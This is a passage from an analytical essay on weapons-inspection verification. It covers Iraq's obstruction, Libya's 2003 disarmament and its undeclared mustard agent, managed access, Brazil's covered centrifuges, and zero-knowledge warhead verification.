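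Her main point is that Iraq had little incentive to open up. New revelations made other governments less likely to lift the sanctions, because each one showed that Iraq had lied before. Continued denial kept the sanctions in place too. If sanctions continue whether or not a state opens up, refusing adds almost no penalty, and even a small harm from revealing secrets is reason enough to stay closed. Confessing also exposed Iraq to a penalty that an innocent state with a clean past would not have faced.

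No single motive explains Iraq's obstruction over all twelve years. Until 1995 Iraq obstructed largely because it was hiding things. Fear of a coup explains the blocked visits of the late 1990s much better, since they were concentrated at the palaces and the security services. By 2002 missing records may explain much of the remaining problems, although the presence of minders at interviews suggests that officials were still afraid of what scientists might say.

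### How good was Washington's inference?

An observer in 2002 had good reason to suspect Iraq. It had lied about nearly every weapons program, its biggest secrets had come out through a family quarrel, and some of its accounts of how it had disarmed were demonstrably false. In mid-January 2003, inspectors found 12 empty chemical warheads that Iraq had not declared and a cache of papers on uranium enrichment in a scientist's home. Iraq's list of weapons scientists stopped at 1991, although UNSCOM had shown that the programs continued after that. Resolution 1441 put the burden of proof on Iraq, and in February Secretary of State Colin Powell reminded the Security Council that inspectors "are not detectives" (*Secretary of State Speech on Iraq's Failure to Disarm*, Jewish Virtual Library).

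Iraq's obstruction was strong evidence that it was armed only if a *disarmed* Iraq was unlikely to obstruct, and nobody in Washington seems to have examined how likely that was. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50 percent chance that Iraq is armed and thinks that an armed Iraq would obstruct 95 percent of the time. If a disarmed Iraq would do so only 5 percent of the time, obstruction raises the chance that Iraq is armed to 95 percent. If a disarmed but frightened Iraq would obstruct 80 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 54 percent. South Africa's conduct is little help in estimating how likely a disarmed Iraq was to obstruct, because South Africa's president, unlike Saddam Hussein, was not hiding from assassins.

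The count of missing weapons was weaker evidence than it sounded. Inspectors could not verify what had happened to 2,160 kilograms of growth medium, and the White House calculated how much anthrax it could have produced. At the briefing, the official listed the gaps and then asked what had happened to "all of these weapons of mass destruction". Iraq had plainly broken its duty to account for the missing items, but the gaps barely indicated whether it still had them. It may have destroyed them in July 1991, and secret destruction would leave the same gaps in the records as secret storage.

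American intelligence also concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, but Coe and Vaynman report that these conclusions rested almost entirely on presumption. Analysts reasoned that Iraq was so good at concealment that they should not expect direct evidence. If a lack of evidence is equally likely whether or not there are weapons, it should indeed not change anyone's mind. But the 2002 estimate was then little more than the mid-1990s estimate carried forward. Kelley says that much of what governments gave the inspectors in 2002 consisted of ten-year-old suspicions that the inspectors had already resolved.

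### Openness after the observer has decided

On January 21, 2003, a reporter asked whether Bush had made up his mind. His spokesman answered that the issue was whether Saddam was disarming and that it was up to Saddam to show it, according to the White House's *Excerpts from the Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2003). The next day, a day before Rice's article appeared, Bush said that "the dictator of Iraq has got weapons of mass destruction", according to the White House's *Presidential Remarks 1/22/03* (2003).

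An observer who is nearly certain that a state is cheating can still change its mind if it thinks inspections are likely to catch violations. If it starts out 99 percent sure and thinks each visit has a 50 percent chance of catching a violator, one clean visit lowers its certainty only to 98 percent, but ten independent ones lower it to about 9 percent. If it thinks each visit has only a 5 percent chance, ten clean visits still leave it 98 percent sure. Washington's position was close to this second case. The official at the briefing compared the task to finding four, seven or ten trucks in California with 100 inspectors, and said that inspections could not work unless Iraq cooperated. Under that assumption, clean inspections were almost no evidence of compliance, and Washington could judge Iraq only by its attitude.

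With an invasion force gathering, Iraq's willingness to cooperate could not prove much, because refusing would have meant the end of the regime and a violator would also have let inspectors in. The evidence had to come from what the inspectors found. The nuclear inspectors could account for the old program and saw no trace of a new one.

Inspectors also heard rumors faster than they could disprove them. Kelley recalls claims that enriched uranium was buried in graveyards, which made no technical sense, and that there were weapons factories under Saddam's palaces. UNSCOM inspected the palaces in 1998 and found no factories, and neither did the thousands of foreign troops who later lived there. As late as 2003, he says, Washington was pressing the nuclear team to declare publicly that there were "unsettled issues", and it chose minor ones that nobody was likely to resolve. Kelley is not a neutral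 witness, because he was one of the inspectors Washington doubted, but the Survey Group's findings on nuclear weapons support him.

Coe and Vaynman believe that enough openness would have satisfied the United States. Iraq could in principle have let inspectors watch every possible site continuously and permanently, at a small fraction of the cost of a war. This assumes that Washington mainly wanted reassurance about weapons, which historians still dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) sorts them into a security school, which holds that the Bush administration chiefly wanted to remove the threat from Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, no inspection could have prevented the war, because the decision did not depend on what inspectors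 found. If the security school is right, more months of clean inspections might have mattered, but only if Washington believed that inspectors could find hidden weapons.

Iraq's best chance to prove its case was in July 1991, when the hidden weapons still existed and inspectors could have counted them. Admitting to them then would have been embarrassing and might have prolonged the sanctions, but the sanctions lasted another twelve years anyway. In 2003 the United States was demanding an explanation for the weapons Iraq said it had destroyed on its own, not for the 28,000 munitions UNSCOM had destroyed.

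## Libya: surrendering the weapons programs in 2003

When Libya renounced its weapons programs in December 2003, it let the United States remove most of its nuclear equipment. Iraq, by contrast, had destroyed its hidden weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present and could never prove that they were gone. Libya also had to offer stronger proof than South Africa, which had built its bombs while it was outside the NPT. Libya had joined the treaty in 1975 and had been violating it since the early 1980s by hiding nuclear imports and experiments from the IAEA.

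Another promise would have had little credibility, since Libya had already been promising for 28 years not to build a bomb. In *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?*, Salama quotes the Libyan announcement of December 19, which pledged disarmament "in a transparent way that could be proved". The pledge covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles with a range of more than 300 kilometers.

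### What left the country and what stayed

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, flew to Tripoli on December 28. According to Hart and Kile, in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, Libyan officials told him that the nuclear program involved 12 sites, four of them previously undeclared. In *One Year Later in Libya*, Cirincione and Prasad (2004) counted ten previously secret sites. They may have counted differently, since the IAEA's list of 12 includes a headquarters building, a desalination plant and several storerooms.

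Other figures also need checking:

| Item | Figure in circulation | What the records support |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | more than 4,000 | about 4,000 casings; 22 complete machines |
| Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | about 2 tonnes | about 1.7 tonnes, none of it enriched |
| Scud-C missiles (range 800 km) | 5 | 5, all sent to the United States |
| Chemical bombs | 3,000 to 3,563 | over 3,500, all unfilled, destroyed in 2004 |
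| Mustard agent | 23 tons | about 25 tonnes declared, none destroyed before October 2010 |

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed in a cylinder called a rotor. In March 2004, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, American officials showed reporters some of what they described as more than 4,000 Libyan centrifuges. Salama reports that David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, objected that these were only casings and doubted that more than two had rotors.

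The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) mostly supports his account. Libya had received two complete advanced centrifuges and ordered 10,000 more, but had received no rotating parts for them. It had also bought 20 complete older machines and most of the parts for another 200. By Salama's estimate, making the uranium for one bomb takes six tons of gas and about 750 centrifuges running for a year. Libya's 22 complete machines would have needed more than 30 years, and Libya had less than a third of the gas.

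Kelley, one of the two inspectors who examined Libya's bomb designs, writes that Western intelligence did not know about them until Libya declared them. The inspectors had one day with the drawings before the drawings went to the United States under IAEA seal. Libya said that it had received them in late 2001 or early 2002, had never acted on them and had no others. The IAEA found it surprising that a government working so hard on enrichment had not even assessed the designs. It also conceded that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove that there were no others. Drawings, unlike centrifuges, can easily be copied, so handing them over did not show that Libya had kept none.

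Some nuclear material remained in Libya under inspection. In July 2004, inspectors went to Sabha, in the south, to check Libya's stock of uranium ore concentrate, which is several processing steps away from bomb material. They counted 6,367 drums, the number Libya had declared, according to the agency's August 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

Libya was still trusted much less than South Africa, which had kept its enriched uranium. Libya had to give up even a cylinder of unenriched uranium gas. Kelley points out that the IAEA did not require this, since its rules allow any state in compliance to hold weapon-grade uranium under inspection. The pressure came from other governments, which judged Libya by its past, much as employers in Spence's model judge applicants by traits they cannot change.

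### Why surrender can prove more than a visit

A government can quickly expel inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002, and resume work with the equipment they had been monitoring. Libya's equipment was shipped to Tennessee, so Libya would first have had to buy or build replacements. That would have been especially hard because it had bought nearly all its nuclear technology abroad. A country whose own engineers could make centrifuges would recover much sooner, so surrendering its equipment would be weaker evidence that it had given up its weapons program.

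Surrender also separates compliant states from violators in a different way than inspection does. A visit works as a signal only if inspectors might catch a violator, which is the chance p in the earlier condition. A violator that surrenders its equipment loses its program even if p is zero. Suppose the equipment is worth 1 to a government that has given up on a bomb and 10 to one that still wants it, and that either government would lose 5 to sanctions if it refused to hand the equipment over. Only the government that has given up on a bomb will surrender everything.

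Two things can spoil this signal:

- **A violator may surrender only part of its program.** If it hands over 30 percent and hides the rest, it loses equipment worth 3. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught and then losing 10, its total expected loss is 4. That is less than the 5 it would lose by refusing, so it copies the honest state.
- **The program may not be worth much.** If it is failing and worth only 3 even to a government that still wants a bomb, that government will give it up to avoid a loss of 5. The surrender then reveals little about the government's intentions.

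Surrendering even a failing program makes observers safer, because the equipment is gone. Libya's surrender of its nuclear program is probably best read as showing that it could not build a bomb soon, but as weaker evidence that Qaddafi no longer wanted one.

### How free Libya was to refuse

The American and British governments presented Libya's decision as voluntary and also took credit for it, and they had grounds for both. Libya had been under sanctions for years, mainly because of terrorism, including the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. According to Salama, former Clinton administration official Martin Indyk says that Libya offered in secret talks as early as May 1999 to give up its weapons. Washington did not consider the programs an imminent threat and wanted to settle Lockerbie first.

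In March 2003, a few days before the invasion of Iraq, the head of Libyan intelligence approached his British counterparts. Nine months of secret talks followed, and CIA and MI6 officers visited Libya in October and December. That October, a coalition led by the United States intercepted a German-owned freighter that was bringing centrifuge parts to Tripoli. Libya was therefore still importing equipment seven months after it began negotiating the end of its nuclear program. It may have wanted to be able to continue the program, or nobody may have canceled the order.

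Bush administration officials argued that Qaddafi acted because he feared sharing Saddam's fate. Qaddafi reportedly told the Italian prime minister that he would do whatever the Americans wanted because he had seen what happened in Iraq. But the 1999 offer came long before the invasion, and the March 2003 approach came slightly before it. Cirincione and Prasad think that the 250,000 American troops in the region had some effect but that Qaddafi mainly wanted Western contracts and markets. Fear of invasion could explain the timing, and sanctions could explain why he had sought a deal since 1999.

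Either way, refusing would by then have badly hurt Libya, and a government that still wanted a bomb might have made the same announcement. Hiding the centrifuges would also have been difficult, because Western intelligence had good information about Libya's main supplier, the A. Q. Khan network. So Libya's decision to disarm is weaker evidence of its sincerity than what it disclosed without being forced to. The bomb drawings are the best example. Another is a container of centrifuge parts that was missed when the freighter was stopped. It reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya reported it to the IAEA and then shipped it out of the country.

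### What the inspectors could not establish

Kelley and a French colleague did the weapons inspections in about 30 person-days and visited about 20 facilities. No government briefed them on the Libyan program. They noticed that everything Libya had declared was within about 100 kilometers of Tripoli, but they had no outside information pointing to other sites.

Libya's first account of more than 20 years of secret work was four pages long. It left out efforts to obtain designs for a plant to make heavy water, which some reactors need to produce plutonium. The IAEA learned about these efforts from former employees of a foreign company that had acted as a go-between. Libya acknowledged the efforts when asked and said that the work had not gone far.

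The IAEA concluded in its final report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its findings. The agency uses this phrase when it has too little information to confirm a statement but nothing credible that contradicts it. Libya had given inspectors unrestricted access, beyond what its agreements required, but the agency could not fully reconstruct some parts of the program because so little paperwork existed.

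Kelley is less complimentary about Libya's openness. Libya refused his team political and financial documents, apparently because they would have exposed corruption among officials. Corruption is not evidence of a bomb program, so Libya had another reason for secrecy, though not one that other governments would feel much need to respect. Kelley also writes that cooperation stopped quickly once Washington and London were satisfied and the sanctions ended. The IAEA reports that Libya went on granting every visit the agency requested, so the two accounts may describe different kinds of cooperation. But a state that has already received its reward does have less reason to volunteer anything.

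### The chemical weapons that Qaddafi kept

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and declared its stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban. It soon destroyed its unfilled bombs, but did not start destroying its sulfur mustard, a liquid that blisters the skin and lungs, until October 2010. Four months later, a heating unit in the destruction plant broke down. An uprising against Qaddafi began around the same time, and a UN embargo blocked the replacement part, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. By then, the OPCW (2011) reports, Libya had destroyed 13.5 tonnes of mustard, or 55 percent of what it had declared, and 555.7 tonnes of precursor chemicals, or 40 percent. The rest of the declared mustard was still in a desert depot during a civil war, seven years after Qaddafi's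 promise.

Rebels killed Qaddafi in October 2011. On November 1, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons, which he had never declared. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012.

The OPCW did not publish the size of the hidden stock at that point, but its later figures allow an estimate:

| Sulfur mustard | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed by February 2011 | 13.5 |
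| Stored in bulk, destroyed in April and May 2013 | 8.8 |
| Hardened mustard, still to be destroyed in May 2013 | 2.45 |
| Loaded in shells, bombs and bomb cartridges, still to be destroyed in May 2013 | 1.6 |

The last three figures come from the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013). The first three rows match what Qaddafi had declared, since they total almost 25 tonnes and 13.5 tonnes is about 55 percent of that. The other 1.6 tonnes, in munitions, adds about 6 percent to the declared stock. These filled munitions almost certainly belonged to the hidden stock, because Qaddafi had declared only unfilled bombs and Libya had destroyed all of those in 2004.

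Early accounts conflict on whether Libya's undeclared shells were filled. In January 2012, an OPCW spokesman said the newly found shells were not loaded, according to CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*. Asharq Al-Awsat (2014) reported that the undisclosed munitions did contain mustard. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) supports the second account, reporting that Libya destroyed its last filled shells and bombs by January 26, 2014.

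The hidden stock was small and seems to have been of no use to Qaddafi during the war, but it matters more as a test of his openness. For seven years, Libya looked like a state that had declared everything, and it had let the OPCW watch it destroy thousands of bombs. Observers learned of the omission only because the government fell. It is unclear why he kept the stock, but the nuclear and chemical cases fit the theory. Hiding centrifuges was risky because foreign intelligence agencies were watching the suppliers, while a few tonnes of old mustard were unlikely to be noticed. However, Libya also volunteered bomb drawings that nobody knew about, which is evidence against the theory.

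### What Libya got in return

The economic rewards came fairly quickly. The UN had already lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after the Lockerbie settlement. The United States ended its travel restrictions in February 2004 and its trade sanctions in September, and it unfroze about $1 billion in Libyan assets. The European Union lifted its trade embargo that October.

In November 2004, Qaddafi complained to a French newspaper that other governments had not really compensated Libya, and warned that other countries would not follow its example. He said he had received no security guarantees and too little help in converting military programs to civilian use. Rashed (2025) notes in *From Tripoli to Tehran* that Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam claimed in 2003 that America had committed to defending Libya. The published announcement contains no such commitment, and Qaddafi's complaint a year later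 suggests he had no private one either.

In March 2011, a NATO-led coalition began military operations in Libya in support of the uprising. Saif al-Islam told Russian television that the lesson was never to trust NATO governments, because they could change their minds overnight and start bombing. An essay by Ludovica Castelli for the Stimson Center describes how Iran and North Korea used the case. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for loading his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handing it to the West, and compared the rewards he got in return to sweets given to a child. In 2016, North Korea's state news agency said that Saddam and Qaddafi could not escape destruction after giving up their nuclear programs "of their own accord". This is wrong about Saddam, who gave up Iraq's program after losing a war.

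### Would the program have saved him?

Qaddafi did not have a bomb to give up. Libya lacked rotors and gas, and in Castelli's account its program was badly managed and its institutions were too weak to use the money and black-market help it received. If Libya had carried on, it might have obtained what was missing in the eight years between the announcement and his death. But its supplier network was exposed by 2003, and the United States and Britain knew what it had been buying. If Qaddafi had refused to disarm, he would more likely have faced continued sanctions or an attack than acquired a weapon that could protect him, and the mustard agent he kept did not deter NATO.

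This is a good argument that disarming was not a mistake for Libya, but it is less reassuring for a government whose program works. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons by 2011, and its leaders could reasonably conclude that NATO would not have bombed a nuclear-armed Libya. They could also conclude that sanctions relief does not commit anybody to leave a disarmed government in power, which is the commitment problem in Coe and Vaynman's model.

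If other governments believe this, surrender becomes a harder signal for sincere states to send. In the example above, a sincere state lost 1 by handing over its equipment and 5 by refusing. Suppose it now sees a 10 percent chance of an attack that the program would have deterred, and that it would lose 50 in the attack. It would then lose 6 on average by surrendering, so it refuses, and an observer can no longer tell it apart from a violator. Raising the sanctions to 7 would persuade it to surrender again, and a violator would still refuse if the program were worth more than 7 to it. A believable security guarantee would also work, without hurting anyone.

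The effect of Qaddafi's fall in 2011 on other states' nuclear decisions is hard to measure. North Korea had left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, so Libya's fate gave it a justification for what it was already doing. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in 2015, four years after Qaddafi's death. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018 while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying, which may have damaged Iran's trust at least as much as Qaddafi's fall did.

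Libya came up again in April 2025, during talks between Washington and Tehran. According to Rashed, Senator Tom Cotton said President Trump would prefer a deal like Libya's, and Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu also praised the Libyan model. Rashed thinks Libya was an exception, but he wrongly claims it had been enriching uranium to 80 percent. The 80 percent uranium was reactor fuel that the Soviet Union supplied, and the IAEA has never reported that Libya enriched any uranium itself.

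The talks had not produced an agreement when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Rashed had expected Iran to insist on keeping some ability to enrich uranium. A state that keeps that ability can restart its program if the other side breaks its promises, but that also means its restraint proves less than Libya's surrender did.

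## Proving compliance while keeping secrets

Inspectors need to see enough to catch a violator, while a compliant state wants them to see nothing else. Diplomats and physicists have tried to satisfy both by redesigning inspections to reveal fewer secrets without making violators harder to catch.

Covering sensitive equipment can let a penalty separate innocent states from violators when none could before. In the earlier example, no penalty worked when secrets were worth 8 to innocent states and 2 to violators, the chance of detection (p) was 50 percent, and a caught violator lost 10 (L). Suppose covers cut every state's secrecy cost by three quarters. Opening then costs an innocent state 2 and a violator 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 on average, so any penalty between 2 and 5.5 separates them. But covers can also hide a violation. If they lower p to 10 percent, opening costs the violator only 1.5 on average,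 less than it costs the innocent state, and again no penalty works.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host has to let the inspectors in but negotiates what they see, an arrangement diplomats call managed access.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host may remove sensitive papers, put shrouds over equipment, log off computers and choose the gates that inspectors use. It may limit sample analysis to testing for certain listed chemicals or their decay products. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion that prompted the inspection. It might lift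 part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

The host may also ask inspectors to pick a fixed number of buildings. Suppose a site has 50 buildings and inspectors may enter any 10. If the violation is in one building, they have a 20 percent chance of finding it, and if it is spread over five, they have a 69 percent chance of entering at least one of those. The host exposes only a fifth of its buildings but cannot steer inspectors away from the ones involved in a violation.

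The timetable could give a cheating state a full day to move things out unrecorded. The host learns which site is under suspicion at least 12 hours before the team lands, and has up to 12 hours after the landing to start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Inspectors take over the recording once they reach the perimeter, but the host can put off access for up to 108 hours after the landing. Inspectors may take air and soil samples just outside the perimeter, which helps if the violation left traces.

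Restricting sample analysis to listed chemicals also means that inspectors will miss unlisted weapons. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018 was not on the convention's lists, and members added its chemical family only the following year. It is unclear how effective managed access would be against a determined cheat, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

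### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil and the IAEA argued for most of 2004 over covers that hid Brazil's centrifuges from inspectors. Brazil was about to start up a uranium enrichment plant at Resende and said that its centrifuges contained a valuable invention. Most centrifuges have one magnetic bearing, but Brazil's had two. *Brazil as Litmus Test* (Squassoni and Fite) says that Brazil reportedly worried it would have only two hours to hide the design before foreign inspectors entered.

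When inspectors arrived in April, Brazil kept much of the equipment hidden and let them watch only the uranium entering and leaving. The IAEA wanted to see the machines because operators can switch from making reactor fuel to making bomb material by connecting the machines differently or running the gas through them more times. On October 19, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves while panels hid the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*.

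Brazil and the IAEA settled in November. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently shroud the bearings in the first section of the plant but had to redesign the casings in later sections. The IAEA would add seals and surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the groups of centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005), ElBaradei, the agency's head, said the arrangement allowed "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets.

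The settlement makes sense because inspectors can learn a lot about where the uranium goes from the pipes and the gas, but little from the bearings. However, covering parts of the machines makes it harder to estimate independently how much each one can enrich. Critics of the IAEA's usual approach to centrifuge plants had already complained that it does not check this capacity. An operator could understate it and use the spare capacity to process undeclared uranium.

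The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, doubted Brazil's reason for secrecy and argued in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* that Brazil was more likely hiding where the design had come from. Brazil had arrested a former employee of a German centrifuge firm in 1996, and there was evidence that he and other experts had helped its program. Brazil insisted that its technology was entirely its own. Even if the Wisconsin Project was right, a foreign design would not mean that Brazil was diverting uranium, just as South Africa's use of illegal suppliers did not mean that it still had a bomb.

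Brazil also benefited from a fairly good reputation. It had run a secret weapons program from 1975 until the late 1980s, but had since banned military nuclear work in its constitution. Powell said publicly that Brazil had no interest in a bomb, and the State Department told reporters not to confuse the dispute with those over Iran and North Korea. The same panels in an Iranian plant would not have reassured Washington. Inspections at Resende have continued, and in December 2025 ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, trained its own and IAEA inspectors in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants.

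### Machines that show only yes or no

Covers do not help when the secret is in what inspectors must measure. The radiation from a warhead component shows that it contains plutonium, but a detailed reading also reveals something about the design. An information barrier takes the reading, compares it with an agreed limit and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail, for example with a green or red light.

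The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments wanted to put surplus weapons material under permanent IAEA monitoring without first spending years converting it into an unclassified form. They could not show the raw data to international inspectors, because the NPT forbids nuclear powers to help other countries build weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project throughout, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants first looked for an instrument that could not pick up any secrets and did not find one.

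The participants settled on three questions about each sealed container:

- Does it contain plutonium?
- Is there at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in Russian and American weapons?
- Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum?

Gamma-ray energies differ from one isotope to another, so measuring them with detectors would answer the first two questions. Combining those measurements with a neutron count would give the mass. The inspector would see the answers but not the numbers behind them.

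In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that a host that knows the limits also knows exactly how much plutonium it can hold back. If the minimum is 2 kilograms and a real component contains 4, the host can keep half of the plutonium and still get a green light. This mattered less for the Trilateral Initiative, because its purpose was to lock material away and the remaining 2 kilograms would still be locked up. The participants had decided against trying to prove that the items came from warheads, which would have required comparing them with a genuine one.

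They also had to decide how many containers to check. Their informal rule was that cheating with about 1 percent of the stock could matter strategically. If 10 of 1,000 containers are fake, inspectors have to test about 260 at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

### Who trusts the machine?

An information barrier has to satisfy both the host and the inspector. The host fears that the machine will leak its secrets, perhaps through a hidden transmitter or a memory chip that inspectors take home, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to give a passing result whatever it measures. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication, and each makes the other harder. If the host keeps the machine in its own country, it has time to tamper with it, but if the inspector brings the machine, the host cannot be sure what is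 in it.

Under the Trilateral Initiative, each machine would come from the country where inspectors would use it, and that country's security officials would approve it. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea 2001) says the IAEA would test it with plutonium samples, some of which should pass and some fail. That would catch a machine that always showed a green light, but not necessarily one that recognized the test samples and worked correctly only for them, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected a test. Inspectors would like to take the machine apart after it has measured a real component, but the host has good reason to refuse, because by then the machine has processed secret data. Shea wrote in 2001 that authentication was still the IAEA's hardest task.

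The joint working group concluded the next year that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. But the group was judging its own work, and no inspector had yet relied on such a machine in a real inspection, so its conclusion probably shows that a solution was feasible, not that one already existed. A prototype was not ready for a demonstration until 2009.

The project ended for political reasons before either country put any material under the system. By late 2001 a model agreement was almost complete, but the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda under which the project had been endorsed, and Vladimir Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. A separate American-Russian deal on surplus plutonium had already drawn attention away. In a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that the new governments decided to "end the effort,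 call it a success, and walk away". In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood argue that the model agreement could still be the basis for a new one.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

Glaser and colleagues wanted to avoid the trust problem by never recording the secret. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

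An example with marbles shows how a state could prove compliance while keeping secrets. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If the totals are equal, the bags were equal, but Bob cannot work out how many marbles the bags held because he never saw the buckets' original contents. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, Bob would have had only a one in ten chance of leaving it for last.

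In the warhead version, which they published in *Nature* in 2014, the inspector wants to know whether an item matches a reference warhead. A neutron beam passes through the item, and detectors behind it count how many neutrons get through at each point. Those counts would form an X-ray-like picture of the design, so the host preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture. If the host expects a count of x at some point, it preloads 1,000 − x there.

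| Point on the array | Expected count (x) | Preload | Reading with a genuine item | Reading with an altered item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| B | 650 | 350 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Here the altered item lets 450 neutrons through at point A, perhaps because someone removed some plutonium. With a genuine item, every point reads 1,000, and the inspector learns only that the items match.

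Real counts vary at random, and larger counts vary more. A count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17 (the square root of 300), and one that averages 650 by about 25. If the host loaded exactly 700 and 350, an inspector who saw many readings could work out x from how much they varied. So the preload has to vary at random in the same way a neutron count would. The total then varies by about 32 at every point, whatever x is. A reading of 1,150 would still be very unlikely to occur by chance, because it is more than four times that far from 1,000.

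A dishonest host could also load 550 at point A to match the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two arrays and the inspector chooses at random which one goes behind the reference and which behind the test item. If the arrays differ, the inspector has a 50 percent chance in each round of putting the altered one behind the reference, which produces readings of 850 and 1,150 and exposes the cheat. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 percent after five rounds, when a cheat has about a 1 in 32 chance of having escaped.

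The method reveals information about the design only if the items differ. An honest host therefore gives away almost no secrets, while a cheat risks both being caught and revealing design information. The detectors are also fairly easy to trust because they need no electronics. They contain a gel in which a neutron can leave a visible bubble.

The first evidence came from computer simulations, in which a 2012 version of the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. In 2016 the team tested it in a laboratory with real neutrons. According to Physics World, they arranged 5-centimeter cubes of steel and aluminum in various ways, choosing these metals because they absorb neutrons differently. The method could tell matching arrangements from altered ones. Princeton University (2016) listed unsolved problems, including how inspectors could confirm that the reference was a real warhead,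 how both sides could trust the preloaded detectors in storage, and whether it was safe to fire neutrons at a live weapon.

The reference may be the hardest of these. If the host supplies a dummy as the reference, a row of identical dummies will pass. Inspectors could reduce the risk by choosing a warhead at random from a missile on duty, because a government is unlikely to defend itself with dummies. The method also wouldn't show whether a government had declared all its warheads. It could prove that 100 warheads are genuine, dismantle them all and keep another 10 in a tunnel. Similar methods might one day help with AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions a proposed test that would show an auditor only whether a randomly chosen chip was in use.

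### The inspections that biology never got

Governments could not agree even on managed access for biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants, accept some random visits and submit to an investigation if another member accused them.

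The American drug industry strongly opposed random visits. A company may spend years improving a strain of microbe, and because microbes reproduce, a visitor who left with a few cells on a swab could grow the strain. Chemical manufacturers worried less about this and had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. To meet the objection, Tóth's text gave the host wide discretion over what visitors saw, but this would also have protected a host that was cheating.

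On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text of the protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. Washington argued that the protocol would put national security and business secrets at risk without catching violators. In the earlier model, suppose that c is 1, L is 10 and a visit has a 5 percent chance of finding a weapons program. An innocent state loses 1 by opening and a violator loses 1.5 on average, so only a penalty for refusing in the narrow range between 1 and 1.5 would lead the innocent state to open and the violator to refuse.

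Washington had a point that cheating would be hard to detect. A laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine lawfully keeps anthrax, so a machine that reported only whether anthrax was present would prove very little. A weapons program differs mostly in quantity and purpose, and a cheat can grow a batch in ordinary equipment and sterilize the equipment before visitors arrive. Vaynman and Volpe describe this problem for technologies whose civilian and military uses look alike. Supporters of the protocol replied that it could be useful without catching a cheat in the act, because declarations would give intelligence agencies a fixed account to compare with other evidence and a cheat would have to keep its story consistent for years.

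Members of the convention also disagreed about export controls, a dispute that even perfect protection of trade secrets would not have settled. China, Iran and several developing countries wanted members to stop restricting exports of biological equipment to one another. The United States and its allies refused because those restrictions were one of their few practical means of slowing a weapons program.

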